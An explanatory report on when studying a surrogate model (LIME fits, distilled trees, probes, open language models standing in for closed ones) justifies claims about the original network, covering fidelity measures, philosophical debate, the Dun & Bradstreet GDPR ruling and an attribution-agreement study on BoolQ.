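# When explaining a surrogate model counts as explaining the original network

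## What a surrogate model is and what its explanation claims

A surrogate model is a simple model that people study in place of a complicated one. In machine learning the complicated one is usually a neural network, a function with thousands or billions of numbers that are set by training and mean nothing to a person reading them. In this report, $f$ is the trained network that somebody wants to explain (the original network) and $g$ is the surrogate. In the standard case, a researcher runs $f$ on many inputs, fits $g$ to the outputs, and then studies $g$, which may be a weighted sum of five inputs or a decision tree (a flowchart of yes/no questions). The researcher then reports what they find in $g$ as a fact about $f$, but this inference needs an argument.

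The best-known example is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed as a way to explain any classifier one prediction at a time. Suppose the classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". LIME takes one post, deletes words at random to make a large set of altered copies, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the words that remain. The fit minimises

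$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2$$

where $z$ is an altered copy of the post $x$, $z'$ is the list of words still in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. A cap on the number of words keeps $g$ short enough to read. Ribeiro and colleagues did this to a classifier that got 94% of held-out posts right. In one explanation the important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, and they concluded that nobody should trust the classifier. The evidence was a set of weights in $g$, and the verdict was about $f$.

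LIME is a local surrogate, so it only has to imitate the network around one input. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) write in *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* that all such methods build a neighbourhood of inputs around the case, then train a readable model on the network's outputs for those inputs. They argue that the choice of neighbourhood determines what the explanation means, and different methods use very different neighbourhoods. For one record in a census dataset, LIME and another method, KernelSHAP, gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

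### Fidelity

The usual defence of a surrogate is its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs agree with the network's on a stated set of inputs. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, writes the disagreement as

$$D_\mu(g,f)=\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\big[(g(X)-f(X))^2\big]$$

$D$ is the average squared gap between the two outputs over inputs $X$ drawn from a distribution $\mu$, called the evaluation distribution. Low $D$ means high fidelity. The evaluation distribution need not match the fitting distribution, which supplied the inputs for fitting $g$.

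The subscript is easy to overlook, but it matters a lot. Burger trained a small network on a two-dimensional toy problem, picked 50 points near its decision boundary, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. Mean squared disagreement was 0.0536 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the point being explained. Only 4.3% of the evaluation inputs fell that close, so the lower figure is a correct average, but mostly over inputs farther from that point.

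Raw squared error is hard to compare across problems, so many people divide it by the variance of the network's outputs. The quantity $1-D_\mu(g,f)/\mathrm{Var}(f)$ is then the share of the network's variation that the surrogate reproduces. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, uses this quantity for linear surrogates and calls it the linearity score.

Most surrogates have only been shown to match the original model on a finite sample, but a few come with a guarantee. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes "born-again trees", an algorithm that compiles a random forest (many decision trees that vote) into a single tree with the same output on every possible input. This can take a lot of computation. Even deciding whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in the worst case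 as the problem grows. The paper also mentions a compromise, which is to require exact agreement only on plausible inputs.

"Plausible" here usually refers to the data manifold, the region of input space where real data lie. A census record with a negative capital gain is off-manifold because the field cannot go below zero. So is a record whose values are each ordinary but never occur together. If $\mu$ covers only real data, $f$ and $g$ can differ by any amount off the manifold despite a high fidelity score.

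### What people fit, and what they conclude

Copying a network's outputs is only one way to build a surrogate for it. The table lists the main practices that use one model to learn about another.

| Stand-in | What people fit it to | What they read off it | What they conclude about the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME fit | The network's outputs on altered copies of one input | Weights of a linear model | Which features drove this prediction |
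| SHAP regression | The network's average outputs when only some features are known | A Shapley value for each feature | How much each feature contributed |
| Distilled policy | The actions that a network chooses | Branches of a decision tree | The rule behind the agent's behaviour |
| Probe | Labels, to be predicted from the network's internal activations | The probe's accuracy | What the network represents, or uses |
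| Reward model | Human preferences, or an agent's recorded actions | Scores for different behaviours | What the agent's goals are |
| Replacement model | The outputs of the network's internal parts | A graph of interacting features | The steps behind an answer |
| Open language model | Nothing (it has its own separate training) | Its attributions and internals | Why a closed model answered as it did |

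(A Shapley value is a feature's contribution averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed. SHAP is the family of methods that estimate it.)

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes, and distilling one means training a simpler policy to imitate it. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) distilled a network that plays the video game Pong into a decision tree of under 1,000 nodes, which also played perfectly, and then proved properties of the tree. They planned to run the tree in place of the network, so the proofs only had to be about the tree. Someone who ran the network but cited the tree's proofs would be further claiming that the network has the same properties, which Bastani and colleagues did not need to defend.

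Fidelity, as the formula above defines it, does not apply to a probe. As Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, a probe is a classifier $g$ trained to predict a property of the input from the activations of $f$ at some layer. The network's own output is not used in the training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical case, in which a linear probe on layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. The 94% measures agreement with the human labels. From it the text infers that the model "is determining the truth of a statement" by its early to middle steps. Belinkov objects to such inferences because a probe can find information in the activations that $f$ never uses.

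Reward models have a similar gap. A reward model scores behaviour, and its developers may fit it to people's judgements about which of two answers is better, in which case the fit uses no data about the agent's inner workings. If they infer it from an agent's actions instead, they fit it to what the agent did in the recorded situations, but people want to know what the agent was trying to achieve.

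The last row differs from the others because nobody fits the surrogate to its target. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) ask when researchers can study an open language model, whose internals anyone can inspect, and draw conclusions about a closed one that they can only query. Any similarity between the two models comes from similar training on similar text. Chlenski and colleagues still call the open model a surrogate, and as with a LIME fit, the question is whether explaining it counts as explaining the target.

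### Three claims about the network

We need two more terms to distinguish the conclusions in the table. An attribution is a score for how much one input feature contributed to an output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as a division of the credit for a single prediction among the features, and they stress that every way of dividing it rests on assumptions. Every method requires a choice about what it means for a feature to be absent, for instance. An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or internal activation to see how the output changes. Sarpong and Commey warn against treating attributions as the effects of interventions, since most methods compute something weaker. Chlenski and colleagues avoid this problem by computing attributions from interventions. They delete one sentence from a prompt and measure how much the model's preference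 for "yes" over "no" changes.

A surrogate can resemble its network in three respects, and the claims get stronger in this order.

The *same outputs* claim is that $g$ and $f$ give nearly the same answers on inputs from the evaluation distribution. To support it, researchers compare $g$ and $f$ on inputs that weren't used to fit $g$, and name the distribution those inputs came from. This requires only query access to $f$.

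The claim of *same dependence on inputs* is that changing a feature affects $g$ and $f$ alike. People who read LIME weights as reasons for $f$'s output need this claim. It can be tested by making the same changes to the inputs of both models, or by comparing their attributions under a method whose assumptions suit the question. Querying the models is again enough, although some of the inputs may have to be off-manifold.

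The *same mechanism* claim is that the internal steps by which $g$ reaches its output correspond to the steps in $f$. Evidence for this claim has to include interventions inside $f$, so gathering it normally requires access to $f$'s internals.

Chlenski and colleagues have nearly the same ladder, under the names prediction, attribution and mechanistic fidelity.

If a surrogate and the original model gave the same output on every input, their outputs would also depend on the inputs in the same way. Intervening on an input just produces another input, on which the two would also agree. A born-again tree and its forest agree in this way. In practice, high fidelity can fail to establish the same dependence on inputs only because fidelity scores cover some inputs and leave out others, including many that an intervention would create.

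The gap between dependence and mechanism is different because no amount of querying can close it. The forest collects votes from many trees and the born-again tree follows a single path, but querying them could not tell them apart. As *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) recounts, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm on the same functional architecture.

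Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a more readable component to reproduce the outputs of certain blocks inside a language model, then swapped it in to create a replacement model. In an 18-layer model, the replacement picked the same next word-piece as the original on about half of a set of test prompts. To study a single prompt, they added correction terms that cancel the remaining error, so the outputs match exactly by construction. They say this match does not guarantee that the mechanisms are the same. To test the mechanisms, they perturbed features in the original network and checked whether the effects were those the replacement model predicts.

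### A claim about the world

All three claims are about $f$, but they are easily mistaken for claims about the subject matter of its training data. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the newsgroup training examples, and 99% of those were in the class "Atheism". A large weight on "Posting" is evidence about the classifier and that collection of posts, but not about atheists.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that people want different things from an explanation. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to, including its quirks. A biologist looking for genes that affect a leukaemia patient's response to a drug does not care about the particular model, and would be happy for an explanation to credit an informative gene that the model ignored. To show that this choice affects the results, they trained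 a model to predict mortality without giving it body mass index. One version of the Shapley value assigned body mass index no importance, while another assigned it some because it correlates with features the model did use. The first result is right for auditing the model, but the second might be useful for studying mortality.

Fidelity does not close this gap either. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, and it accounted for 87% of the variance in actual costs, compared with 78% for an ordinary linear regression. A linear surrogate fitted to the network reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's predictions but accounted for only 67% of the variance in actual costs, less than the ordinary regression fitted without the network.

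The size of that drop is a little suspicious. If both linear models were exact least-squares fits scored on the same sample, the figures would imply that a simple linear correction could lift the network from 87% to 98%, which is hard to believe for insurance bills. Part of the drop probably comes from the fitting or the test sample. But the general point does not depend on the size of the drop, since a perfect copy of a network also copies its mistakes. In Eshbaugh's data on Californian house prices, the surrogate was about equally faithful to the network in middle-income and high-income areas (a score near 0.65 in both), but it predicted prices worse than the network in middle-income areas and better in high-income ones.

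### Two inputs that nearly coincide

Models that perform equally well often rely on different features. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, and Vidal and Ferry treat it as the normal situation in applied machine learning. The smallest possible example of the effect is a good test case for surrogates.

Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, say the readings of two thermometers that hang side by side. Standardise them, so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and let their correlation be 0.99. The network returns the first reading and the surrogate returns the second:

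$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1,\qquad g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$$

On data like these, the mean squared disagreement is $1+1-2(0.99)=0.02$. The network's outputs have variance 1, so the surrogate reproduces 98% of that variance, more than the 92% that Eshbaugh counts as high fidelity. But the network ignores $x_2$ and the surrogate ignores $x_1$, so anyone who explained $f$ by reading $g$ would name the wrong thermometer despite the high fidelity score.

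## Whether a model that works differently can explain a network

In the thermometer example, the surrogate imitated the network almost perfectly but explained it wrongly. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that surrogates are unfit for explaining any model that makes high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical treatment. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. Several philosophers have replied that many scientific models are wrong in the same sense and still explain things. This is a good reply, but it applies only to surrogates that meet certain conditions, and few people check whether theirs do.

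### Rudin's argument

If a readable surrogate agreed with the network on every input, people could run the surrogate and nobody would need the network. So if the network is worth keeping, a readable surrogate must disagree with it somewhere. A surrogate that agrees with the network 90% of the time explains it wrongly the other 10%, and people who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them. Rudin adds that they cannot trust the network either, since the explanation was supposed to be their reason for trusting it.

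A perfect surrogate makes the network redundant for people who choose which model to run. A hospital with a small decision tree that always matches its network should use the tree. But a defendant or an outside auditor can't choose the model. They want to know about the network already making the decisions, and a perfect readable copy would be very useful to them.

The argument that 90% agreement justifies distrust is weaker, because it treats the rate of agreement on outputs as the share of explanations that are correct. If a lender has a surrogate that reproduces 900 of its network's 1,000 past decisions, it can find the other 100 by running both models and withhold the surrogate's explanations for them. The 900 matching decisions are a harder problem, because the 90% figure is not evidence of how often the surrogate reached them for the same reasons as the network.

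Rudin considers this the more important problem. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be rearrested use age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly accurately from race. She thinks this may have happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that the linear model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may not use race at all beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

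Some made-up numbers show how a linear fit can go wrong in this way. Suppose a network computes a risk score from age alone: 8 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 2 at age 40. In the data, everyone in group A is 30, while half of group B are 20 and half are 40. Let $b$ be 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. The best linear fit is

$$g(\text{age},b)=13-0.3\times\text{age}+b$$

The surrogate matches the network's score for every person in the data, but it adds a point for belonging to group B, and the network does not use group membership. It needs the extra point because the true relationship is curved. A straight line through group B's scores passes through 5 at age 30, where the network's score is 4, and the group term makes up the difference. Querying both models about a 30-year-old in group B would reveal the mistake, since the surrogate gives 5 and the network gives 4, but the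 data contain no such person.

Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The formula above is a perfectly good summary.

Some critics call surrogate explanations rationalisations. A person who rationalises acts for one reason and later gives another, which may fit the action very well. The argument against surrogates is that they compute their outputs differently from the network and sometimes give different outputs, and that a model with both faults cannot provide much understanding of the network. Nearly every surrogate in use has both faults, so the dispute is about whether these faults prevent understanding.

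### Idealisation

The ideal gas law treats a gas as particles that do not interact. Real particles do interact, and the law's predictions are never exactly right, but it still helps to explain why a balloon changes size with altitude. The philosopher Will Fleisher sees a parallel with methods that score the importance of features, such as LIME. Emily Sullivan (2024) reports in *SIDEs* that he considers them a kind of minimalist idealisation, which keeps the factors that make a difference to the outcome and omits or distorts only those that don't. LIME's linear model misdescribes the network, just as the ideal gas law misdescribes a gas, but the simplification makes the important features easier to see.

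If the gas law provides understanding, then a model can explain its target even if it works differently and sometimes disagrees with it. That is enough to defeat the general argument about rationalisation, but it does not show that any particular surrogate distorts only what doesn't matter. Sullivan makes this point against Fleisher. She thinks he shows that these methods are meant to achieve minimalist idealisation, but not that they do.

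Her example of a failure is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later dropped the shortcut. People wanted to know who was responsible for the pollution, and the simplification distorted the answer. ProPublica's linear model has the same flaw if Rudin is right about COMPAS.

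Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, agrees that surrogates can provide understanding but denies that they are idealisations. He focuses on small surrogates for a whole network, such as short lists of rules, and compares them to the toy models of science. Scientific toy models have targets in the world, as full-scale models do, but a toy surrogate's target is another model. Some scientific idealisations are temporary, and scientists hope to restore the missing detail with better computers or mathematics. Restoring all the detail to a surrogate would just reproduce the unreadable network. Páez also rejects the comparison with minimalist idealisation, which has to find the true difference-makers. He thinks there is one correct set of those, whereas many different surrogates can fit a network equally well.

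That last argument proves less than Páez wants. If many surrogates fit equally well, a good fit cannot show what makes a difference to the network, but there is still a fact about what does. A surrogate can use either thermometer, but the network responds only to $x_1$, and we can find this out by changing $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately. People who study networks can repeat this experiment on the network itself as often as they like, which most scientists cannot do with the things they study.

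Páez holds that people understand a network if they can use it successfully and can work out what it would do if the inputs were different. He says a toy surrogate must approximate the network's performance reasonably well, and user studies must show that people can interpret it. One of his examples is a decision tree that researchers extracted from a random forest that predicts diabetes. In a user study, people answered more questions about high-risk groups correctly with the tree than with a list of rules. Páez expects patients to use the tree to see which changes in habits would lower their predicted risk.

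A model can match a network's performance and be easy to interpret without explaining the network. For example, a linear formula for a risk score could meet both conditions but lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the network would give a person from group A a lower score than someone of the same age outside that group.

Two of his other examples support Rudin's argument more than his own. One is a list of rules for predicting strokes, and the other is a checklist for deciding whether to detain defendants before trial. In both cases the researchers fitted the simple model directly to medical or court records, so it was not a surrogate for another model. The checklist used only age and past failures to appear in court, and it did as well as random forests that used 64 features. When a simple model predicts that well, there is little reason to run a complicated one and explain it afterwards.

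### Sullivan's conditions

Sullivan proposes three rules for testing whether a surrogate is a successful minimalist idealisation. Let $X$ be the full set of input features, and let $I_g$ be the features that the surrogate $g$ treats as irrelevant. With $f$ for the network, her rules are

$$\textsf{map:}\quad \forall x\;\; f(x)=g(x)$$

$$\textsf{elimination:}\quad \forall Y\subset I_g\;\; f(X-Y)=f(X)$$

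$$\textsf{prob:}\quad \forall x\;\; P(\textsf{rule}(x))>t$$

*Map* requires the surrogate and the network to give the same output on every input. *Elimination* requires the network's decision to stay the same when we remove any of the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant. *Prob* is a weaker version of either rule that only has to hold with probability above some threshold $t$.

Sullivan's objection to *map* is that matching outputs does not show which features mattered. The objection holds when agreement is measured on a sample, but not when the match is perfect, as it is between a born-again tree and its forest. She suggests that a surrogate may need to satisfy both *map* and *elimination*.

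The ideal gas law is a useful test of the rules because almost everyone accepts it as a good idealisation. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, it gives a pressure of 0.998 bar. The van der Waals equation, which accounts for particle size and attraction, gives 0.994 bar. Leaving out these interactions changes the result by less than half a percent, so they are irrelevant for most purposes. If we compress the gas into a quarter of a litre, they matter much more, because the ideal gas law gives about 100 bar and the van der Waals equation about 62. Physicists know where the law works because, as Sullivan explains, they can derive increasingly accurate corrections to it and see when these become negligible. Someone with a LIME fit usually has no comparable way to tell where it fails.

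Strictly speaking, though, the gas law breaks both *map* and *elimination* even in the large container, because 0.998 and 0.994 are different values. *Prob* does not fix this, because it only lets a rule fail on some inputs, and the gas law is slightly wrong on nearly all of them. The rules work as written for yes/no decisions, where a small numerical error rarely changes the answer, but for numerical outputs they also need a tolerance for the size of the error.

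The thermometer example is a test case for linear surrogates. The network returns $x_1$ and the surrogate returns $x_2$, so the surrogate's output does not depend on $x_1$. Suppose that both thermometers read 2 and that the decision is "yes" if the output is above 1. If we remove $x_1$ by setting it to its average of 0, the network's output falls from 2 to 0 and the decision changes. The surrogate fails *elimination*, as it should. But the network needs a value for every input, and the average is only one possible replacement. If we instead replace $x_1$ with the best linear guess from the other thermometer, $0.99\times 2=1.98$, the decision does not change, and the surrogate passes even though it uses the wrong thermometer.

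The linear formula for the risk score satisfies *elimination* more easily. It uses both age and group, so it treats no feature as irrelevant. It also satisfies *map* for everyone in the data. Catching the mistake requires the converse test, which checks that every feature with a weight in the surrogate makes a difference to the network. Sullivan's ideal includes this, since she wants the *minimum* set of difference-makers, but *elimination* does not require it. The formula fails this test because changing a person's group without changing their age leaves the network's score the same.

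Sullivan concludes that the leading methods often fail. She cites a comparison in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested *elimination* directly, but other researchers had hidden a classifier's most important feature from LIME and SHAP. This is evidence that these methods do not reliably satisfy elimination.

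Sullivan also criticises counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision ("with less debt, you would have got the loan"). Defenders say that these cannot be false because they come from the network itself. She replies that there are many such changes, and that choosing which ones to show is also an idealisation. If the aim is to give people advice they can act on, the method has to leave out race and gender, even if they mattered most to the decision. This is fine for advice but misleading as an explanation of why the loan was refused. Treating features as independent, by contrast, may be harmless when describing the network but makes for bad advice, because in real life changing one thing often changes others.

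She considers using several methods together as one remedy, just as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. She admits that nobody has a good rule for combining methods that conflict, and that several explanations at once can confuse people.

### What the explanation is for

Because of problems like these, Sullivan wants researchers to settle the purpose of an explanation before they test it. Someone who only wants to predict the network's outputs needs a surrogate with high fidelity on the inputs they will meet, and can ignore how the surrogate works. The linear formula for the risk score is adequate for this purpose unless those inputs include a 30-year-old from group B.

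A developer looking for a bug can tolerate a less reliable surrogate, because they can check every lead on the network itself. LIME's large weight on the word "Posting" was one such lead. To check it, a developer can delete the word from a set of posts and run the classifier again. Sullivan thinks *prob* may be enough here. Rudin correctly objects that the developer now has two models to troubleshoot instead of one, but this adds little work when the check takes a few minutes. The bigger danger is treating an explanation that reveals no bug as evidence that there are none, since a local surrogate can miss anything outside its neighbourhood.

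Certifying a system is much more demanding, because the claim covers every input in some domain. Suppose that a network's output must never exceed a limit $L$, and that someone has proved that the surrogate's output never exceeds $L-\varepsilon$. The network is safe as well if

$$|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } x \text{ in the domain}$$

Fidelity scores are averages, so they cannot establish this. Without a worst-case bound, the certifier has to prove the property for the network itself or persuade the operator to run the surrogate instead.

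### Contesting a decision

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know what counted against them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the decision.

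The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The agency also could not use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the system had used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The judges said that, for credit profiles like hers, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

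The judgment does not mention surrogates, but its wording suggests that a surrogate that merely reproduces the decision is not enough, because it may rest on principles that were not used to make the decision. For example, the linear formula for the risk score would lead a member of group B to contest the use of a feature that the network never used. LIME also caps the number of features in its explanation, so it can leave out personal data that the system did use. The company should already have a full list of the inputs, so it does not need to infer them from a surrogate.

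On the other hand, the judges insisted on simplification, and their suggestion for credit profiles was to explain how the result depends on the inputs. They didn't mention internal mechanism. A company could use a surrogate to find changes that are likely to matter, run each one through the real scoring system, and report the results to the customer. Those results would be true of the system however the surrogate worked. This could plausibly satisfy the ruling, although a national court would have to decide each case. But the evidence would come from the scoring system, and the surrogate would only have helped choose which changes to test.

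In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court's adviser, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), had proposed a stricter standard. He thought the customer should be able to check for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and criteria used and the result. The Court did not repeat this phrase. A surrogate with a fidelity score from the company would fail his test, because the customer could not use it to verify that link. Trade secrets can make checking harder, but the Court held that a company relying on them must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

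### Conditions for a defensible surrogate explanation

People who explain a network with a surrogate should be able to meet five conditions.

1. They say what the explanation is for and which claim they are making about the network. If the claim is about its internal mechanism, a surrogate fitted to outputs cannot support it. Even Páez considers surrogates inadequate for work on a network's algorithm.
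2. They state the inputs on which the surrogate is supposed to hold, and show that its errors there are too small to matter for the purpose. These inputs have to include the case being explained and any altered versions that the explanation invites people to imagine, such as the same applicant with a higher income.
3. If they claim to give the network's reasons, they test the features on the network itself. Removing the features that the surrogate leaves out should make no important difference, and changing the ones it relies on should. They also say how they filled in the missing values.
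4. If they give advice about what a person should do, they have evidence about how the features affect one another in the world, which neither the network nor the surrogate can supply.
5. They check that the intended readers draw correct conclusions about the network. Researchers often skip this step. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, of which only 36 included a user study.

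## Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

The thermometer and risk-score examples, both invented, show how a surrogate can match a network's outputs while depending on the wrong inputs. Chlenski and colleagues looked for the same problem in real language models. They took pairs of models, treated one as a surrogate for the other, and measured how well the two agreed on answers and, separately, on which parts of the prompt mattered.

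Nobody fitted these surrogates to their targets, so the results aren't direct evidence of how a fitted surrogate, such as a LIME model, would perform. But they are relevant to the common practice of studying an open model because the closed one can't be accessed.

### How the study measured agreement

Most of the study used BoolQ, a set of 3,270 passages that each come with a true-or-false question. A language model responds to a prompt by giving every possible next word-piece a probability. Companies that sell access to closed models often reveal only the probabilities of the likeliest few, but this is usually enough to compute the log-odds of the two answers:

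$$\ell(x)=\log P(\text{true}\mid x)-\log P(\text{false}\mid x)$$

Log-odds of 0 mean that the model assigns both answers the same probability. If it assigns 0.88 to "true" and 0.12 to "false", the log-odds are about 2.

The attributions come from deleting one sentence of the prompt at a time, a method known as leave-one-out ablation. The attribution of sentence $i$ is the resulting change:

$$\Delta\ell_i(x)=\ell(x)-\ell(x_{\setminus i})$$

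where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without that sentence. If the log-odds fall from 2 to 0.5, the sentence has an attribution of 1.5, so it was pushing the model towards "true". A negative attribution means that it was pushing towards "false".

Their measure of agreement is the squared correlation, $r^2$, between the two models' numbers. Prediction fidelity is the $r^2$ of the log-odds, with one value per prompt. Attribution fidelity is the $r^2$ of the attributions, with one value per deleted sentence (27,516 in all). $r^2$ is more lenient than the average squared gap $D$, because a model that is always twice as confident as another still gets a perfect score.

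The study covered eleven models, or 55 pairs: four Llama models, four Qwen models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The study left out Claude and GPT-5 because their providers don't reveal probabilities. All eleven models are now well behind the best ones.

### What the models agreed on

| Comparison on BoolQ | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|
| Predictions of two models | 0.718 |
| Attributions of two models, deleting sentences | 0.451 |
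| Attributions of two models, deleting single words | 0.168 |
| Attention of two open models | 0.904 |
| Attention of an open model with attributions of another model | 0.002 |

Prediction fidelity was higher than sentence-level attribution fidelity in all 55 pairs. The two most similar models, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, reached 0.956 on predictions and 0.826 on attributions. When the surrogate was open and the target was available only through an online service, the median was 0.669 on predictions and 0.404 on attributions. Chlenski and colleagues also tried three other benchmarks, and across all their settings prediction fidelity was higher in 360 of 385 comparisons.

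A score of 0.451 means that one model's attributions account for less than half of the variation in another's. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 give slightly different probabilities each time, so pairs that include them cannot be expected to reach 1, but repeat runs showed that this noise would still allow 0.913 for the pair it affects most. Two models can also agree a little without responding to what a sentence says. When the researchers shuffled attributions among parts of the prompt that played the same role, in cases where the correct answer and both models' answers were also the same, $r^2$ was still 0.175. Nearly all of this came from deleting the question, which pushes any model away from its answer. For sentences in the passage, shuffling left only 0.017, while the real attributions scored 0.404, so the models do agree to some extent about the content of the passages.

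The much lower figure for single words isn't noise either, because open models give the same result on every run and their median fell just as sharply, from 0.399 to 0.165.

When a closed model is nearly certain of one answer, the other may be missing from the list of likely word-pieces, and the researchers have to skip that case. In pairs that included GPT-4.1, this typically removed about a quarter of the deletions, so the study provides little evidence about the cases where that model was most confident.

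Attention weights control how much each word-piece in a language model draws on earlier ones. The open models had very similar attention patterns, which people sometimes take as a sign that models work in the same way, but these patterns predicted almost nothing about attributions. The comparison is slightly unfair because attributions can be negative and attention weights can't. Average attention explains about 20% of the variation in the size of attributions, ignoring their sign, or 14% for passage sentences. Attention therefore gives some idea of how much a sentence matters, but almost no idea of which answer it supports.

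Chlenski and colleagues got better results from another internal measurement, the distance each deletion moved the surrogate's final internal activations. For passage sentences, this distance explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions. Unlike attention, it measures how the surrogate responds to an intervention.

### Why the gap is partly an artefact

According to the paper's abstract, "models that agree on what the answer is often disagree on why." But the appendix shows that the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is weaker evidence for this than it looks.

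Suppose two models both give log-odds of 3 when the correct answer is "true" and −3 when it is "false", plus noise with variance 1 that is independent between the models. If half of the answers are "true", the correct answer contributes a shared variance of 9, so the models' correlation is $9/(9+1)=0.9$ and $r^2$ is 0.81. But among the prompts whose answer is "true", the only variation is independent noise, and $r^2$ is 0. The overall $r^2$ is high only because both models can tell true from false.

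Attributions do not get this boost, because each attribution is the difference between two log-odds for the same question, so any constant bonus for the correct answer cancels out. To make the comparison fairer, Chlenski and colleagues recomputed both scores separately for each correct answer.

| BoolQ prompts | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
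| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Both models right, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| Both models right, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Separating the answers nearly closes the gap, and looking only at prompts that both models got right reverses it. The reversal calls for some caution because this selection keeps only log-odds with the same sign in both models. Restricting the range this way tends to lower a correlation even if the models are no less alike.

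So the gap is a poor measure of how much less models agree on reasons than on answers. Attribution fidelity itself is better evidence. In the last two rows, the models gave the same answer to every question, yet one model's attributions explained only about half of the variation in the other's. Two models can therefore agree on every answer without closely agreeing on what those answers depended on.

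Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a surrogate. Across the 55 pairs, ranking by prediction fidelity gave almost the same order as ranking by attribution fidelity (a rank correlation of 0.94). Some of this correlation may be due to the smallest Qwen model, which agreed poorly with the others on both measures. Still, someone choosing among several open models could reasonably start with the one whose predictions best match the original network's, then measure its attribution fidelity before relying on it.

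### When one sentence carries the answer

An average over thousands of prompts hides large differences between them. Chlenski and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen 2.5-14B as a surrogate for GPT-4o. For each prompt, they found the sentence in the passage whose deletion weakened Qwen's answer most and called the size of that effect Qwen's "support".

On the third of prompts with the highest support, the most important sentence for Qwen was also the most important for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the other prompts. On the high-support prompts, picking a sentence at random would succeed 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most words with the question would succeed 63%. Much of the agreement therefore comes from passages where the relevant sentence is easy to find, but the surrogate does clearly better than word-matching.

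An auditor can compute support from the open model alone, and so knows in advance which explanations deserve more trust. The pattern also held for five other targets, with 76–86% agreement on high-support prompts and 43–53% on the rest. The surrogate's confidence was no substitute for support, because its most confident answers were no more likely than its other answers to depend on the same sentence as the target's.

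One practical limit is that the surrogate answered "true" on more than four-fifths of the high-support prompts. A true answer in BoolQ usually appears in a single sentence, whereas a false one often depends on something the passage leaves out, which deleting sentences cannot reveal. A second limit is that a surrogate is little help in explaining a mistake it doesn't make, and people often want an explanation because a model has made a mistake. When a target gave a wrong answer on a high-support prompt and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, they had the same top sentence 66–80% of the time. When Qwen answered correctly, this fell to 40–49%. Anyone can detect this problem by checking whether the two answers differ.

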